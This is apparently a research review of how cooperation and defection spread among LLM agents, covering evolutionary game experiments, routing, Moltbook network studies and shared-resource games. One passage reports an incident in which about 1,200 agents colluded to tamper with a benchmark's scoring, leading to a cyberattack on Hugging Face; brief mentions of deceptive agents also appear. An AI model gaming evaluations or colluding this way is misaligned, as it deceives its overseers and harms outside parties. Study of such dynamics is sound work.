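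Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all released in 2025 or 2026. Each model wrote strategies with three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then turned them into code. Populations of 12 agents then went through a Moran process, in which agents with higher payoffs are more likely to be copied and each copy replaces an existing agent. The process ran until only one attitude remained.

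When the three attitudes started out equally common, the cooperative one won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompting style. The neutral one narrowly won in the other two, and it almost always cooperated with cooperative partners. An earlier study by Willis and other colleagues, with ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, found a similar advantage for cooperation.

Unlike the cooperators in the lattice models, these cooperative strategies retaliate. With GPT-5.4 Mini's standard prompt, an aggressive agent earned 1.08 points per round against a cooperative one, while two cooperative agents earned 3.00 each. On a four-neighbour lattice, a lone aggressive agent would earn 4.3 points per round in total, and each of its neighbours about 10.1. It would earn less than its neighbours, unlike a lone unconditional defector in the models, and so have good reason to copy them. Whether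 isolated defectors can last among AI agents may therefore depend more on whether their partners retaliate than on how the defectors are connected.

Errors weaken this protection. When Zúñiga Bolívar reversed 10% of all moves at random and started with eight aggressive agents out of 12, aggression took over in 52% to 77% of runs. An attitude that starts with two thirds of the population would take over about 67% of the time if payoffs made no difference, so in most cases the errors had removed the advantage of cooperating without giving aggression much of an advantage.

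Willis and colleagues reached a bleaker conclusion in larger groups. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, smaller models current in the first half of 2026. Each model wrote strategies under either a "collective" or a "selfish" instruction. In a simulated population of 512 users, each user repeatedly compared results with one random other user and could adopt that user's model and instruction. Users decided whether to switch using Hauert and Szabó's imitation formula, with K = 1 and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This makes copying quite noisy, since a user switches 55% of the time when its result is 0.2 worse than the other's and 45% of the time when it is 0.2 better.

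| Game and group size | Users with a collective instruction at the end | Welfare, from worst (0%) to best (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods, groups of 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods, groups of 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk, groups of 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk, groups of 64 | 9% | 23% |

In the collective-risk game, everyone benefits if at least half of the group contributes. Outcomes in a third game, about a shared resource, were also much worse in groups of 64. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some happen to contain only collective agents, which then do well enough for others to copy them.

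The incentives changed with group size too. In the public goods game, the group's contributions are doubled and shared equally, so a player who contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Players also saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't punish a particular defector. Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that population size or the method of copying may explain why the two studies disagree, but the difference between playing in pairs and in large groups could be enough on its own. Willis and colleagues note that their simulation leaves out real users' loyalties and switching costs.

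Messages between agents can change which type spreads. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, measured the payoffs of neutral, benevolent and deceptive agents built on Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from 2025, and used the replicator equation to calculate which type would grow. In the calculations for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with messages, selection favoured benevolent agents and eliminated deceptive ones. Without messages, neutral agents usually prevailed, but deceptive ones could persist in some cases. In a four-player public goods game, by contrast, messages nearly doubled what a single deceptive agent earned among three benevolent ones, from 3.76 to 7.13 per round.

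### What selection does without anyone intending it

Pilgrim and colleagues added the control that Vallinder and Hughes's study lacked. They simulated a market of 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

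| Market | Correct answers in round 1 | Correct answers in round 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for the length of the output | 37% | 10% |
| No payments; random replacement | 38% | 67% |

In the neutral market, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points, although with only ten runs this could be chance. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore have come from the rewriting rather than from selection. In the second market, selection clearly lowered accuracy. Nobody had rewarded wrong answers, but prompts that discouraged the model from showing its working saved money, and the model then made more mistakes.

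The agents here did not play a game against one another, know the payment rule or copy anyone. The market still changed how they behaved, because it determined whose prompt the next agent received. Cooperative or exploitative behaviour could likewise spread or disappear as a side effect of something else that operators pay for, such as speed or low cost. The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma would then poorly predict which strategy survives.

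None of the selection experiments above also restricts copying to an agent's own partners in a fixed network. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for output, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. A small group of defectors may have no contact with other defectors in its work, but its behaviour can still spread by imitation if operators everywhere can adopt its instructions.

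The winner can even depend on who compares results with whom. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 in another version of the collective-risk game. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's remaining units.

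Copying the agents one plays against can have the opposite effect to copying from a wider population. Players in the same group face the same risk, so whoever contributes less earns more than the others. Huynh and colleagues calculated that imitation in a population of only six agents therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups selected by imitation reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups, imitation at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share.

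### How little the agents adjust

The same study suggests that agents often don't respond much to incentives while they play. A group gains from reaching the target only if the risk of catastrophe is above 50%. Yet four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every risk level above zero. Four also contributed at zero risk, when contributing could only lose them money. Human groups in the original version of the game reached the target half the time at 90% risk and never at 10%.

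Some of this comes from the instructions. When Huynh and colleagues told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered, most contributed much less at zero risk. But only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed little at low risk and a fair share at high risk. Three of the models usually identified the better-paying option when asked separately, but still contributed about the same at low and high risk.

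The agents reacted to their partners. With partners who always contributed a fixed amount, differences between those partners explained 69% to 92% of the variation in four models' contributions, while risk explained very little. But the agents rarely made the choices that would have earned them the most. They played 186 of 1,000 games against scripted partners perfectly, and in all 186 the best choice was the fair share. So these agents fit neither standard rule well. A myopic player would have contributed nothing in many of these games, and an imitator would have moved its contribution towards that of whichever partner earned more.

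In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to the size of payoffs. Pairs of identical agents played 10,000 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas of ten rounds each, in five languages. The models were the same as in the collective-risk study, except that GPT-5.4 Nano replaced GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers multiplied all payoffs by factors between 0.01 and 1,000, which leaves the game the same, like changing the currency.

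Cooperation nevertheless changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. At the smallest stakes, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative. Han and colleagues also calculated an evolutionary model's predictions for the same games, and the agents' overall behaviour differed from them. An agent's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's.

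Agents that mostly repeat their earlier choices would behave more like players who never change strategy, a case Vainstein and colleagues left for future work, than like the imitators in their simulation. A defecting agent would keep defecting among successful cooperators until its operator replaced it, whether or not it belonged to a larger cluster.

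## What changes when routing decides which agents interact?

In the lattice and mobile-agent models, players meet because they are close together. AI agents meet because a developer connected them, software passed a task from one to another, or one found another online. *Routing* here means any mechanism that selects which agents meet. It can cut defectors off from all partners, not only from other defectors, and it can give a few agents most of the contacts. Either effect can determine how well defectors do, whether or not they form a spanning cluster.

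*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) lists three influences on which deployed agents interact: system design, the search for suitable partners to delegate tasks to, and differences in how active agents are. In practice, these lead to teams with a fixed design, networks that respond to performance, and open platforms.

### Teams with a fixed design

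Developers often decide in advance which agents exchange messages. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) mentions several such research systems. MetaGPT follows the steps of a software development workflow. MacNet arranges its agents in a directed graph without cycles, and Mixture-of-Agents stacks agents in layers that combine earlier outputs. Another simple design is a star, in which a lead agent divides a task among workers and collects their results.

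We need to define a game before we can call any agent in such a team a defector. Suppose an agent cooperates with the agents it exchanges work with by checking its output before passing it on, and defects by skipping the check. Checking takes extra work for the agent and benefits its partners.

A single cooperator keeps defectors from spanning a chain, and one that isn't at an end can split them into separate groups. If each agent independently has a 90% chance of defecting, defectors span a chain of ten only 35% of the time. In a tree where each agent delegates to three others, a defector has one defecting subordinate on average when a third of the agents defect. One third is the percolation threshold for an infinitely deep tree, but real teams have only a few levels.

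In a star network with one lead agent and 20 workers, the size of the largest cluster of defectors depends on whether the lead defects. If the lead cooperates, no two defectors are in contact, so the largest cluster is one worker, even if all 20 workers defect. If the lead defects, it joins every defecting worker into one cluster, so six defecting workers and the lead form a cluster of seven.

The lead also decides the outcome when agents copy only higher earners. Suppose they play the simplified Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5. With six defecting workers, a cooperating lead earns 14, a defecting worker 1.5 and a cooperating worker 1. The defecting workers eventually copy the lead, which never copies them. The same happens with as many as 18 defecting workers, because the lead then still earns 2. If the lead defects, all workers earn nothing, and the cooperating workers copy the lead until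 everyone defects.

Isolated defectors do die out in a star with a cooperating lead, unless nearly all the workers defect. The lead has many partners, so it can earn more than a defector with only one, as in the earlier condition for replacing a lone defector. Being isolated doesn't set defectors apart here, because the design separates every worker from the other workers, whether they cooperate or defect.

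### Why a team of ten has no threshold

A percolation threshold describes what happens as a system grows. In a chain of ten agents, the probability that defectors fill the whole chain rises gradually. It is 35% when each agent has a 90% chance of defecting, 60% when each has a 95% chance, and 90% when each has a 99% chance. In a chain of 1,000 agents, the probability is only about 0.004% even when each has a 99% chance of defecting.

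Whether defectors form a connected cluster also depends on the system's design. If ten agents share one conversation, they are all in contact, so any two defectors form a cluster. If the agents are arranged in a chain, two defectors at opposite ends are isolated from each other. A developer can find the threshold by adding agents only if there is a rule for how the design should grow. For a small team, listing which agents connect the others and what happens if one of them defects is more useful than looking for a threshold.

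Some populations of agents are much larger. Passaro and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents worked together to tamper with the scoring of a benchmark, which led to a successful cyberattack on the company Hugging Face. In a population this large, it makes sense to ask whether one type of behaviour forms a giant cluster. But the agents that helped one another were cooperators in the game they played among themselves, and the harm fell on others.

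### An open platform: Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents post and comment, while people are meant only to watch. The network of contacts was not set in advance, so researchers reconstruct it by drawing a link from each commenter to the post's author.

Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks*, collected data on 39,924 accounts. If we ignore link direction, 99.9% of the accounts belonged to one connected component. An account received comments from 14 others on average, but the median was six and the maximum was 1,031. *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 11,874 agents over 30 days, also found a giant component, containing 97% to 99% of the network.

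The two most active hubs each reached more than half of the network. In the data of Li, Ma and colleagues, which run to 4 February 2026, 22,021 agents had 209,504 links. The median agent had five links, while an account called FinallyOffline had commented on or replied to 16,766 others, about three quarters of the network. The second most active account, Editor-in-Chief, belonged to the same online publication and had reached 13,798. These two accounts created about 15% of all the links. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found that attention was also concentrated, with 10% of agents receiving nearly half of the incoming interactions.

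Sodano and colleagues tested how much the network depends on its hubs by removing accounts and measuring the largest remaining component as a share of its original size.

| Accounts removed | Chosen at random | Most commented on first | Most active commenters first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 75% |
| 5% | 94% | 73% | 59% |
| 10% | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| 20% | 78% | 49% | 15% |

Removing a random 20% of the accounts is equivalent to filling a random 80% of the sites in percolation. After that removal, the largest component was 78% of its original size, out of a possible 80%. So if a random 80% of the accounts were defectors in some game, almost all of them would form one cluster.

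A far smaller share of defectors could be enough if one of them were a hub. Suppose about 220 agents, or 1% of the network of Li, Ma and colleagues, defected, and FinallyOffline was one of them. About three quarters of the other defectors would be linked directly to it. If FinallyOffline cooperated instead, much of that cluster might become disconnected, unless another hub held it together. A large open network can therefore resemble the star, in that its connectivity depends on a few accounts.

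### What counts as isolated on Moltbook?

Very few accounts in these networks are isolated. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports small separate clusters at the edge of the network, but by Sodano and colleagues' figures, only about 0.1% of accounts are outside the main component. This is partly because the networks include only accounts that have made or received a comment. Moltbook counted more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, and most of them don't appear in any of these networks.

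The answer also depends on what counts as contact. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) built two networks from the same 12 days of data. In one, a comment created a link, and about 0.06% of possible links existed. In the other, posting in the same topic forum linked two agents, and 62% of all pairs were linked, mainly because so many agents used the general forum. Excluding forums with more than 100 members left only 804 agents, in 99 communities.

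Most links also go one way. In the comment network of Price and colleagues, only about 1% of links were returned, and the largest group whose members could all reach one another by following links in their own direction contained 18% of the agents. Sodano and colleagues put the equivalent group at 33.5%. Behaviour that passed in only one direction between commenters and authors could reach fewer agents than the giant component contains.

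In Price and colleagues' data, the median account was active for about two and a half minutes, and 46% of accounts posted or commented only once. A network that combines 12 days of activity can therefore connect agents that were never active at the same time. In the mobile-agent model, by contrast, a cluster had to span the population at a single moment.

The Moltbook studies describe who commented on whom, but they don't identify cooperators and defectors or measure payoffs. Price and colleagues also warn that the platform's weak checks made it hard to tell agents from people. The hubs may not last either. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that no agents kept a dominant influence over time and that agents barely adapted what they wrote to those they interacted with. The second finding gives little support to the idea that behaviour spreads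 along these links.

### How does routing differ from random movement?

In Vainstein and colleagues' model, players move slowly and at random. A player's neighbours therefore change a few at a time, and the player is as likely to move towards a defector as away from one.

A router can connect any two agents for the next task, however far apart they were in the contact graph. If it pairs agents at random each time, the population is well mixed, and defectors win in the basic model.

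A router that takes past results into account can steer work away from defectors, which random movement cannot do. Vainstein and colleagues note that other models let players move in response to their payoffs or to who their neighbours are, which requires some ability to process information. Those models are a better starting point for studying routing than models of random movement.

In the mobile-agent model, a player could only have as many neighbours as fitted within its interaction radius. A router has no such spatial limit on how many partners it can give one agent. An operator can run many copies of a popular agent at once, so a single configuration can become a hub.

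### Choosing partners by their past conduct

When past conduct affects who gets partners, routing is a form of what biologists and economists call partner choice. Researchers first studied this in people, and *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) cites several of the experiments. Barclay and Willer found that partner choice led people to compete in generosity. Sylwester and Roberts found that cooperators benefited when people chose partners by reputation. Wang, Suri and Watts let people add and drop partners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which increased cooperation and the number of links between cooperators.

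Simulated players that aren't language models can also learn whom to connect with. *Q-Learning-Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which learned changes to the network stabilized cooperation better than fixed strategies did.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested partner choice with language-model agents. Their system, RepuNet, works as follows:

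1. After an encounter, each agent writes a short description of the other's reputation and gives it a score between −1 and 1.
2. If the agent is satisfied or dissatisfied enough, it passes its opinion on to others as gossip.
3. Agents use these reputations to decide whether to keep, drop or form links for future encounters.

The researchers tested the system in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a resource-sharing game and an investment game. Cooperation collapsed in all three without the system, but with it, cooperators formed lasting, closely connected clusters and cut off agents that exploited others. Removing any one part of the system reduced cooperation. The agents also kept a record of their own reputation, so the system may have changed how they behaved as well as whom they met.

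*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) reports a less clear result from a smaller test. Eight agents played 16 rounds of a public goods game. Cooperating cost an agent 5 cents per partner and gave each partner 10 cents. After each round, agents could keep or drop a partner, or add a new one. In the mixed groups, four small, older models (Mistral, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-3) each ran two of the agents.

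The Mistral agents in these groups cooperated at least 94% of the time, and the Phi-3 agents no more than 37%. But choosing partners did not always isolate the defectors. In the groups that started with a small-world network, agents ended up with an average of 6.5 out of seven possible partners. On average, only two of the 28 possible links were missing, so a Phi-3 agent in a typical group would still have had at least five partners. When all eight agents ran the same model, the more cooperative models gained links and the less cooperative Gemma 3 lost them. The study did not include a comparison with groups whose links stayed fixed, so the results don't show whether choosing partners increased cooperation.

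Partner choice changes what it means for a defector to be isolated. In the 2014 model, an isolated group of defectors has lost contact with other defectors but can still exploit or copy cooperators. A defector that everyone has dropped has no one to exploit or copy. It earns nothing from the game, but under imitation it stays a defector, like the players in the 2014 model who never met anyone, unless its operator changes it or shuts it down.

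### What the router measures

A toy model shows how much depends on the router's measure of success. Suppose a router serves 100 agents, ten of which defect against the partners it gives them. Each agent has a weight, and its chance of receiving a task is proportional to that weight. All the weights are equal at first, so the odds that a task goes to a defector are 1 to 9. If every defector's weight falls by 10% a round while the other weights stay the same, the odds after n rounds are

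(1/9) × 0.9ⁿ

After 20 rounds, they are about 1 to 74. If defection instead raises the measured score, so that each defector's weight rises by 10% a round, defectors receive more than half of the tasks after 24 rounds.

| Round | Defectors' share of tasks if their weight falls 10% a round | Defectors' share of tasks if their weight rises 10% a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 22% |
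| 20 | 1.3% | 43% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 83% |

No agent has changed strategy in either case. The population still contains ten defectors, and only their share of the work differs. The defectors would go extinct only if operators retired agents that received little work, or replaced them with copies of busier ones.

Percolation among the defectors hardly matters here. No weight ever reaches zero, so any two agents could still meet. If we count every possible meeting as a link, the defectors remain fully connected even as their share of tasks falls to almost nothing. Actual meetings between defectors, however, become rare. Suppose the router arranges 1,000 meetings a round and picks both partners by weight. About ten of these are between two defectors at first, but after 20 rounds of falling weights there is only about one such meeting every six rounds. The defectors lose contact with one another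 because they are losing work, so their isolation is not the cause of their decline.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether a router favours cooperators or defectors can depend on how it ranks agents. With T = 1.5, an agent paired with a cooperator earns 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Ranking agents by their own earnings therefore favours defectors, while ranking them by their partners' earnings favours cooperators, because a defector's partner always gets 0.

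Real measures can go wrong in less obvious ways. An agent that skips its checks may finish sooner and cost less, so a router that rewards speed or low cost would send it more work. A router that scores only a team's finished product may mark down an agent for an error its partner passed to it. And if the router gives newcomers full weight, a defector with a poor record can start again under a new name.

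### How much influence do hubs have?

A router that keeps sending work to high scorers can create hubs, even if it treated all agents alike at first. Passaro and colleagues used a simulation of the naming game to measure how much influence hubs can have. In this game, two agents each choose one of two words and succeed if the words match. It is a coordination game, so matching benefits both agents and neither is tempted to exploit the other.

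The researchers ran the game with policies extracted from four older language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4) instead of having the models play live. Each policy gives the probability of choosing a word, given the outcomes of an agent's last five interactions.

The researchers tested how easily a minority could overturn an established convention. They started with 10,000 agents that all used the same word, then made some of them committed agents, which always used the other word. The critical mass was the smallest share of committed agents that converted the population in at least half of the runs. The table gives the medians across all models and word pairs.

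| Position of the committed agents | Critical mass, most heterogeneous network | Critical mass, nearly homogeneous network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 3% | 6% |
| Random | 16% | 13% |
| Agents with the fewest links | 35% | 15% |

On the most heterogeneous network, a minority placed at the hubs could therefore be about one sixth the size of a minority placed at random. Results varied widely around the medians, though. In 27 of the conditions tested, at least 95% of the population had to be committed, while in some others with Llama, a few dozen committed agents or fewer were enough.

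A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that critical mass depends on the minority's share of interactions. An agent participates in interactions in proportion to its number of links. The best-connected 2.5% of agents average 55 links, compared with 8.6 across the whole network, so they account for about 16% of all participation. The least-connected 35% have about four links each and account for about 17%. A random 16% of agents accounts for about 16%. These three critical masses differ greatly in number of agents but hardly at all in share of interactions.

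By the estimate below, a committed minority can convert the population whether or not it forms a giant cluster. Suppose the committed agents are those with the fewest links, and we follow a link from one of them to another. The second agent has about three other links, each with about a 17% chance of leading to another committed agent. This gives about 0.5 new committed agents per step, so the chain soon ends and the committed agents form only small, separate clusters. The number is about nine if the committed agents are the hubs and about three if they are placed at random, which is enough for a giant cluster in both cases.

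This result doesn't tell us how defectors would fare in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Committed agents cannot die out, because they never switch words, and refusing to switch doesn't earn them more. The other agents respond to their own recent interactions and don't copy higher earners. But the result suggests that, for agents that respond in this way, how a router divides the interactions can matter more than the number of agents of each type.

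Whether a router keeps the same partners together can also matter. With the policy taken from Llama and the words "young" and "old", populations of 1,000 or more agents never agreed on a word when any two agents could meet. When each agent had four fixed partners, they agreed in every run. Reshuffling the partners before every interaction prevented agreement. For most other word pairs, reshuffling did not prevent agreement and often made it faster.

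## What changes when agents interact through a shared resource?

AI agents that share a resource can affect one another without exchanging a message. Agents that call a model through the same account may share a limit on requests per minute, so an agent that sends too many leaves fewer for the rest. An agent can also use up a shared compute budget or clutter a shared database where agents save notes for later. In a game about a shared resource, a cooperator keeps its use low enough for the resource to serve everyone, and a defector takes more.

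If all agents use the same resource, any two defectors are connected, so defectors always percolate, and percolation can't be used to predict which of them will last. If agents use different resources, defectors percolate only above a threshold, but harm spreads through their cluster rather than copied strategies. In the experiments so far, agents seem to have overused resources independently, not by copying one another.

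### Agents on one side, resources on the other

We can draw such a system with agents on one side, resources on the other, and a line from each agent to every resource it uses. *Networks of common property resources* (İlkılıç, 2010) draws cities and their water sources this way. Newman's *Properties of highly clustered networks* does the same for people and the groups they belong to, then links any two people who share a group. If we likewise link agents that share a resource, we get a contact graph like those of the earlier models.

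If 100 agents share one pool, each has 99 neighbours. The defectors form a single cluster whether there are two of them or 90, and whether their number is rising or falling. Cooperators also lose the protection of clusters, because they are all equally close to the defectors. The population is then well mixed, and defectors win under the basic model.

Adding pools doesn't help if every agent can use all of them. İlkılıç proves that such a network is equivalent to one large shared pool.

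### When do defectors percolate across several pools?

Suppose each agent in a very large system uses two randomly assigned pools, and each pool serves six agents. A defector shares each of its pools with five other agents. If a share p of all agents defect, an average of 5p of those five are defectors. Each of them shares its other pool with five more agents, which adds another 5p defectors on average. The chain keeps growing if this average is greater than one, so defectors form a giant cluster once they exceed 20% of the agents.

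Bianconi and Dorogovtsev (2023), in *The theory of percolation on hypergraphs*, derive the general condition. If every agent uses q pools and every pool serves m agents, the threshold is

1 / ((q − 1)(m − 1))

| Pools per agent | Agents per pool | Share of defectors needed for a giant cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Impossible, because the groups are separate |
| 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 20% |
| 2 | 21 | 5% |
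| 3 | 6 | 10% |

Agents that use many pools lower the threshold. If half the agents use one pool and half use three, the average is still two, but the threshold for pools of six falls from 20% to about 13%.

In the example with two pools of six, each agent has ten neighbours. A random network in which every agent has ten neighbours would have a threshold of only 11%. Pools raise the threshold because their members are all linked to one another, so many links lead to agents already in the cluster. Newman calls these links redundant. *How clustering affects the bond percolation threshold in complex networks* (2009) reports that grouping also raises the threshold when links, rather than agents, are removed at random.

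The 20% figure depends on the random assignment. If the same six agents share both of their pools, they remain a separate group however many of them defect.

It also assumes that any two defectors in the same pool are connected. A pool with spare capacity might support two heavy users, so we may want to count a connection only if the pool is overloaded. Bianconi and Dorogovtsev analyse the extreme case, in which a group connects its members only if all of them are present, as in a supply chain that needs every part. The same reasoning gives the thresholds for the cases in between, for two pools of six.

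| Defectors needed to overload a pool of six | Share of defectors needed for a giant cluster |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 28% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 6 | 72% |

A developer would therefore need to know how much overuse each pool can absorb, as well as which agents use it.

### What passes through the cluster?

In the model of Vainstein and colleagues, the spanning cluster of defectors formed through copying, but a cluster connected by shared pools need not form that way. When a defector causes an agent's requests to fail, the agent does not learn from this what the defector did, let alone start doing it. A memory store may be an exception, since agents may read one another's notes there and adopt what they find.

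Harm spreads from one pool to another only if agents respond to trouble in the first by changing how they use the second. İlkılıç gives an example with two cities and two water sources. Each city values extra water less the more it already has, and drawing water from a source costs more as total use of that source rises.

| | Both cities use both sources | City 2 loses access to source 1 |
|---|---|---|
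| City 1 draws from source 1 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| City 1 draws from source 2 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| City 2 draws from source 1 | 0.20 | – |
| City 2 draws from source 2 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

City 2 now relies more on source 2, which makes water there more expensive, so City 1 moves part of its demand to source 1. If City 1 shared source 1 with a third city, that city would be affected too. In *Network of Commons* (2008), an earlier version of the paper, İlkılıç showed that the effect does not spread between sources if every extra unit of water is worth the same to a city, so each source can be analyzed separately.

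City 1 passes on the pressure without doing anything wrong. A cooperating agent can also pass on pressure if it switches to another account when its usual one is overloaded. Harm can therefore spread through cooperators even if defectors don't percolate, and it can stop at the first pool even if defectors do percolate.

### Which games fit a shared pool?

Cooperators in a common-pool game limit how much they take from a shared resource, whereas in the public goods games described earlier they contribute to a pool. *The emergence of cooperation from shared goals in the Systemic Sustainability Game* (2021) defines the strategies by how fast players extract the resource. The resource lasts if everyone extracts at the cooperators' rate and runs out if everyone extracts at the defectors' rate. A player's payoff is its own extraction rate multiplied by the current level of the resource.

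A defector in this game always earns more than a cooperator in the same pool, because both face the same resource level and the defector extracts faster. But a cooperator in a healthy pool can earn more than a defector in a depleted one. If defectors extract twice as fast, a cooperator in a pool that is 90% full earns 1.5 times as much as a defector in a pool that is 30% full. Separate pools can therefore protect cooperators much as clusters do on a lattice, if agents compare their earnings with those of agents in other pools.

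*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) uses a simpler version. Ten players can each take up to 10 units from a pool of 100, and the game triples what is left and divides it equally. A player who takes one unit gains 1 but reduces every player's share, including its own, by 0.3, so taking more always increases its own earnings. If nobody takes anything, everyone earns 30, and if everyone takes 10, everyone earns 10.

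That game is still much like a set of pairwise games, because each unit taken does the same damage whatever the others do. A capacity limit makes the damage depend on what the others do. If a system can serve two requests at a time, a request does no harm when at most one other agent makes one, but it overloads the system when two others do. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations* (2013), a review, notes that group interactions cannot in general be reduced to a sum of pairwise ones.

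A player in a pairwise game can also stop cooperating with the partner who exploited it, but in a shared pool, retaliating by taking more hurts everyone. The same problem arose in the large groups that Willis and colleagues simulated.

It can even be unclear which agent is the defector. In another game in *Cooperative Profiles*, two groups draw on one budget to improve their own work, and the whole system fails if either group's work is too poor. An agent that takes very little from the budget may do more damage than one that takes a lot.

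### Agents that compete for a fixed capacity

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four language-model agents compete for a resource with a capacity of one or two units. In each of 30 to 100 rounds, every agent decided whether to request a unit. An agent scored +1 if it requested a unit and total requests were within capacity, or if it made no request and total requests exceeded capacity. Otherwise it scored −1.

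The agents knew the capacity and saw the total number of requests in the last five to ten rounds, but not who had made them. They could not communicate. Many also received a personality, such as optimist or pessimist. The 43 runs included 154 agents in all.

With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. Agents that flipped a coin would have overloaded it in 31%. Mori and Johnson caution that the personalities and other settings also varied between runs, so model size may not explain the difference.

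Their proposed explanation is that agents that reason alike act alike. If the choices of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand among N agents is

1 + (N − 1)ρ

times what it would be if they chose independently. With four agents and ρ = 0.5, that is 2.5 times as much. But correlation cannot be the whole explanation. An overload requires at least three requests, so if demand averaged two, overloads could occur in at most two thirds of rounds, however strong the correlation. At 72.5%, the agents must have requested more than the capacity on average.

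The agents' personalities made a large difference. With three large-model agents and a capacity of one, groups of risk-averse agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. Random requests that match average demand to capacity would overload it in 26% of rounds. That is a demanding standard, because the agents' goal was to maximise their own scores. Random requests maximise those scores when each agent makes a request with a probability of one half, which causes overloads in 50% of rounds. All the groups except the risk-averse ones exceeded that rate too.

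Mori and Johnson also sorted the agents into three types by how they had behaved.

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which it requested a unit | Rounds in which it requested a unit and the system was overloaded | Average longest wait for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48% | 85% | 74% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27% | 59% | 21% | 11 rounds |
| Conservative | 25% | 20% | 18% | 74 rounds |

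The names are slightly misleading, since the "opportunistic" agents requested more often than the "aggressive" ones. The conservative agents come closest to cooperators, and their restraint gained them little. When they did request a unit, the system was usually overloaded.

These types, which the paper calls "tribes", are categories of agents, not groups in contact with one another. The researchers set the sorting algorithm to find three types, and the types partly reflect the prompts. About three quarters of the optimists and trend-followers were opportunistic, and 58% of the risk-averse agents were conservative.

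Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper reports that 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent runs with the large model were "aggressive". If these were the runs with overloads in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must have contributed to an overload in at least 54% of rounds, far more than the 21% reported for aggressive agents.

### Seven small models

A follow-up, *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), used much the same game to test model diversity, learning, group formation and scarcity separately. The seven agents were built on six small models with 124 to 410 million parameters, and two of the agents used GPT-2. The resource's capacity ranged from one to six.

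Each of these agents had a model that received the recent totals as a string of digits and predicted the next one, without reasoning about the game. A separate program used the prediction to calculate the chance that demand would stay within capacity. Each agent had a "disposition", a number that determined whether it tended to follow its model's prediction or do the opposite.

| Version | Do the models differ? | Do dispositions change with experience? | Do groups form? |
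|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Johnson calculated the results for the first two versions and simulated the others 20 times for 500 rounds at each capacity. When the capacity was less than about half the number of agents, version 1 had the fewest overloads. When it was more than about 60% of that number, versions 4 and 5 had almost none.

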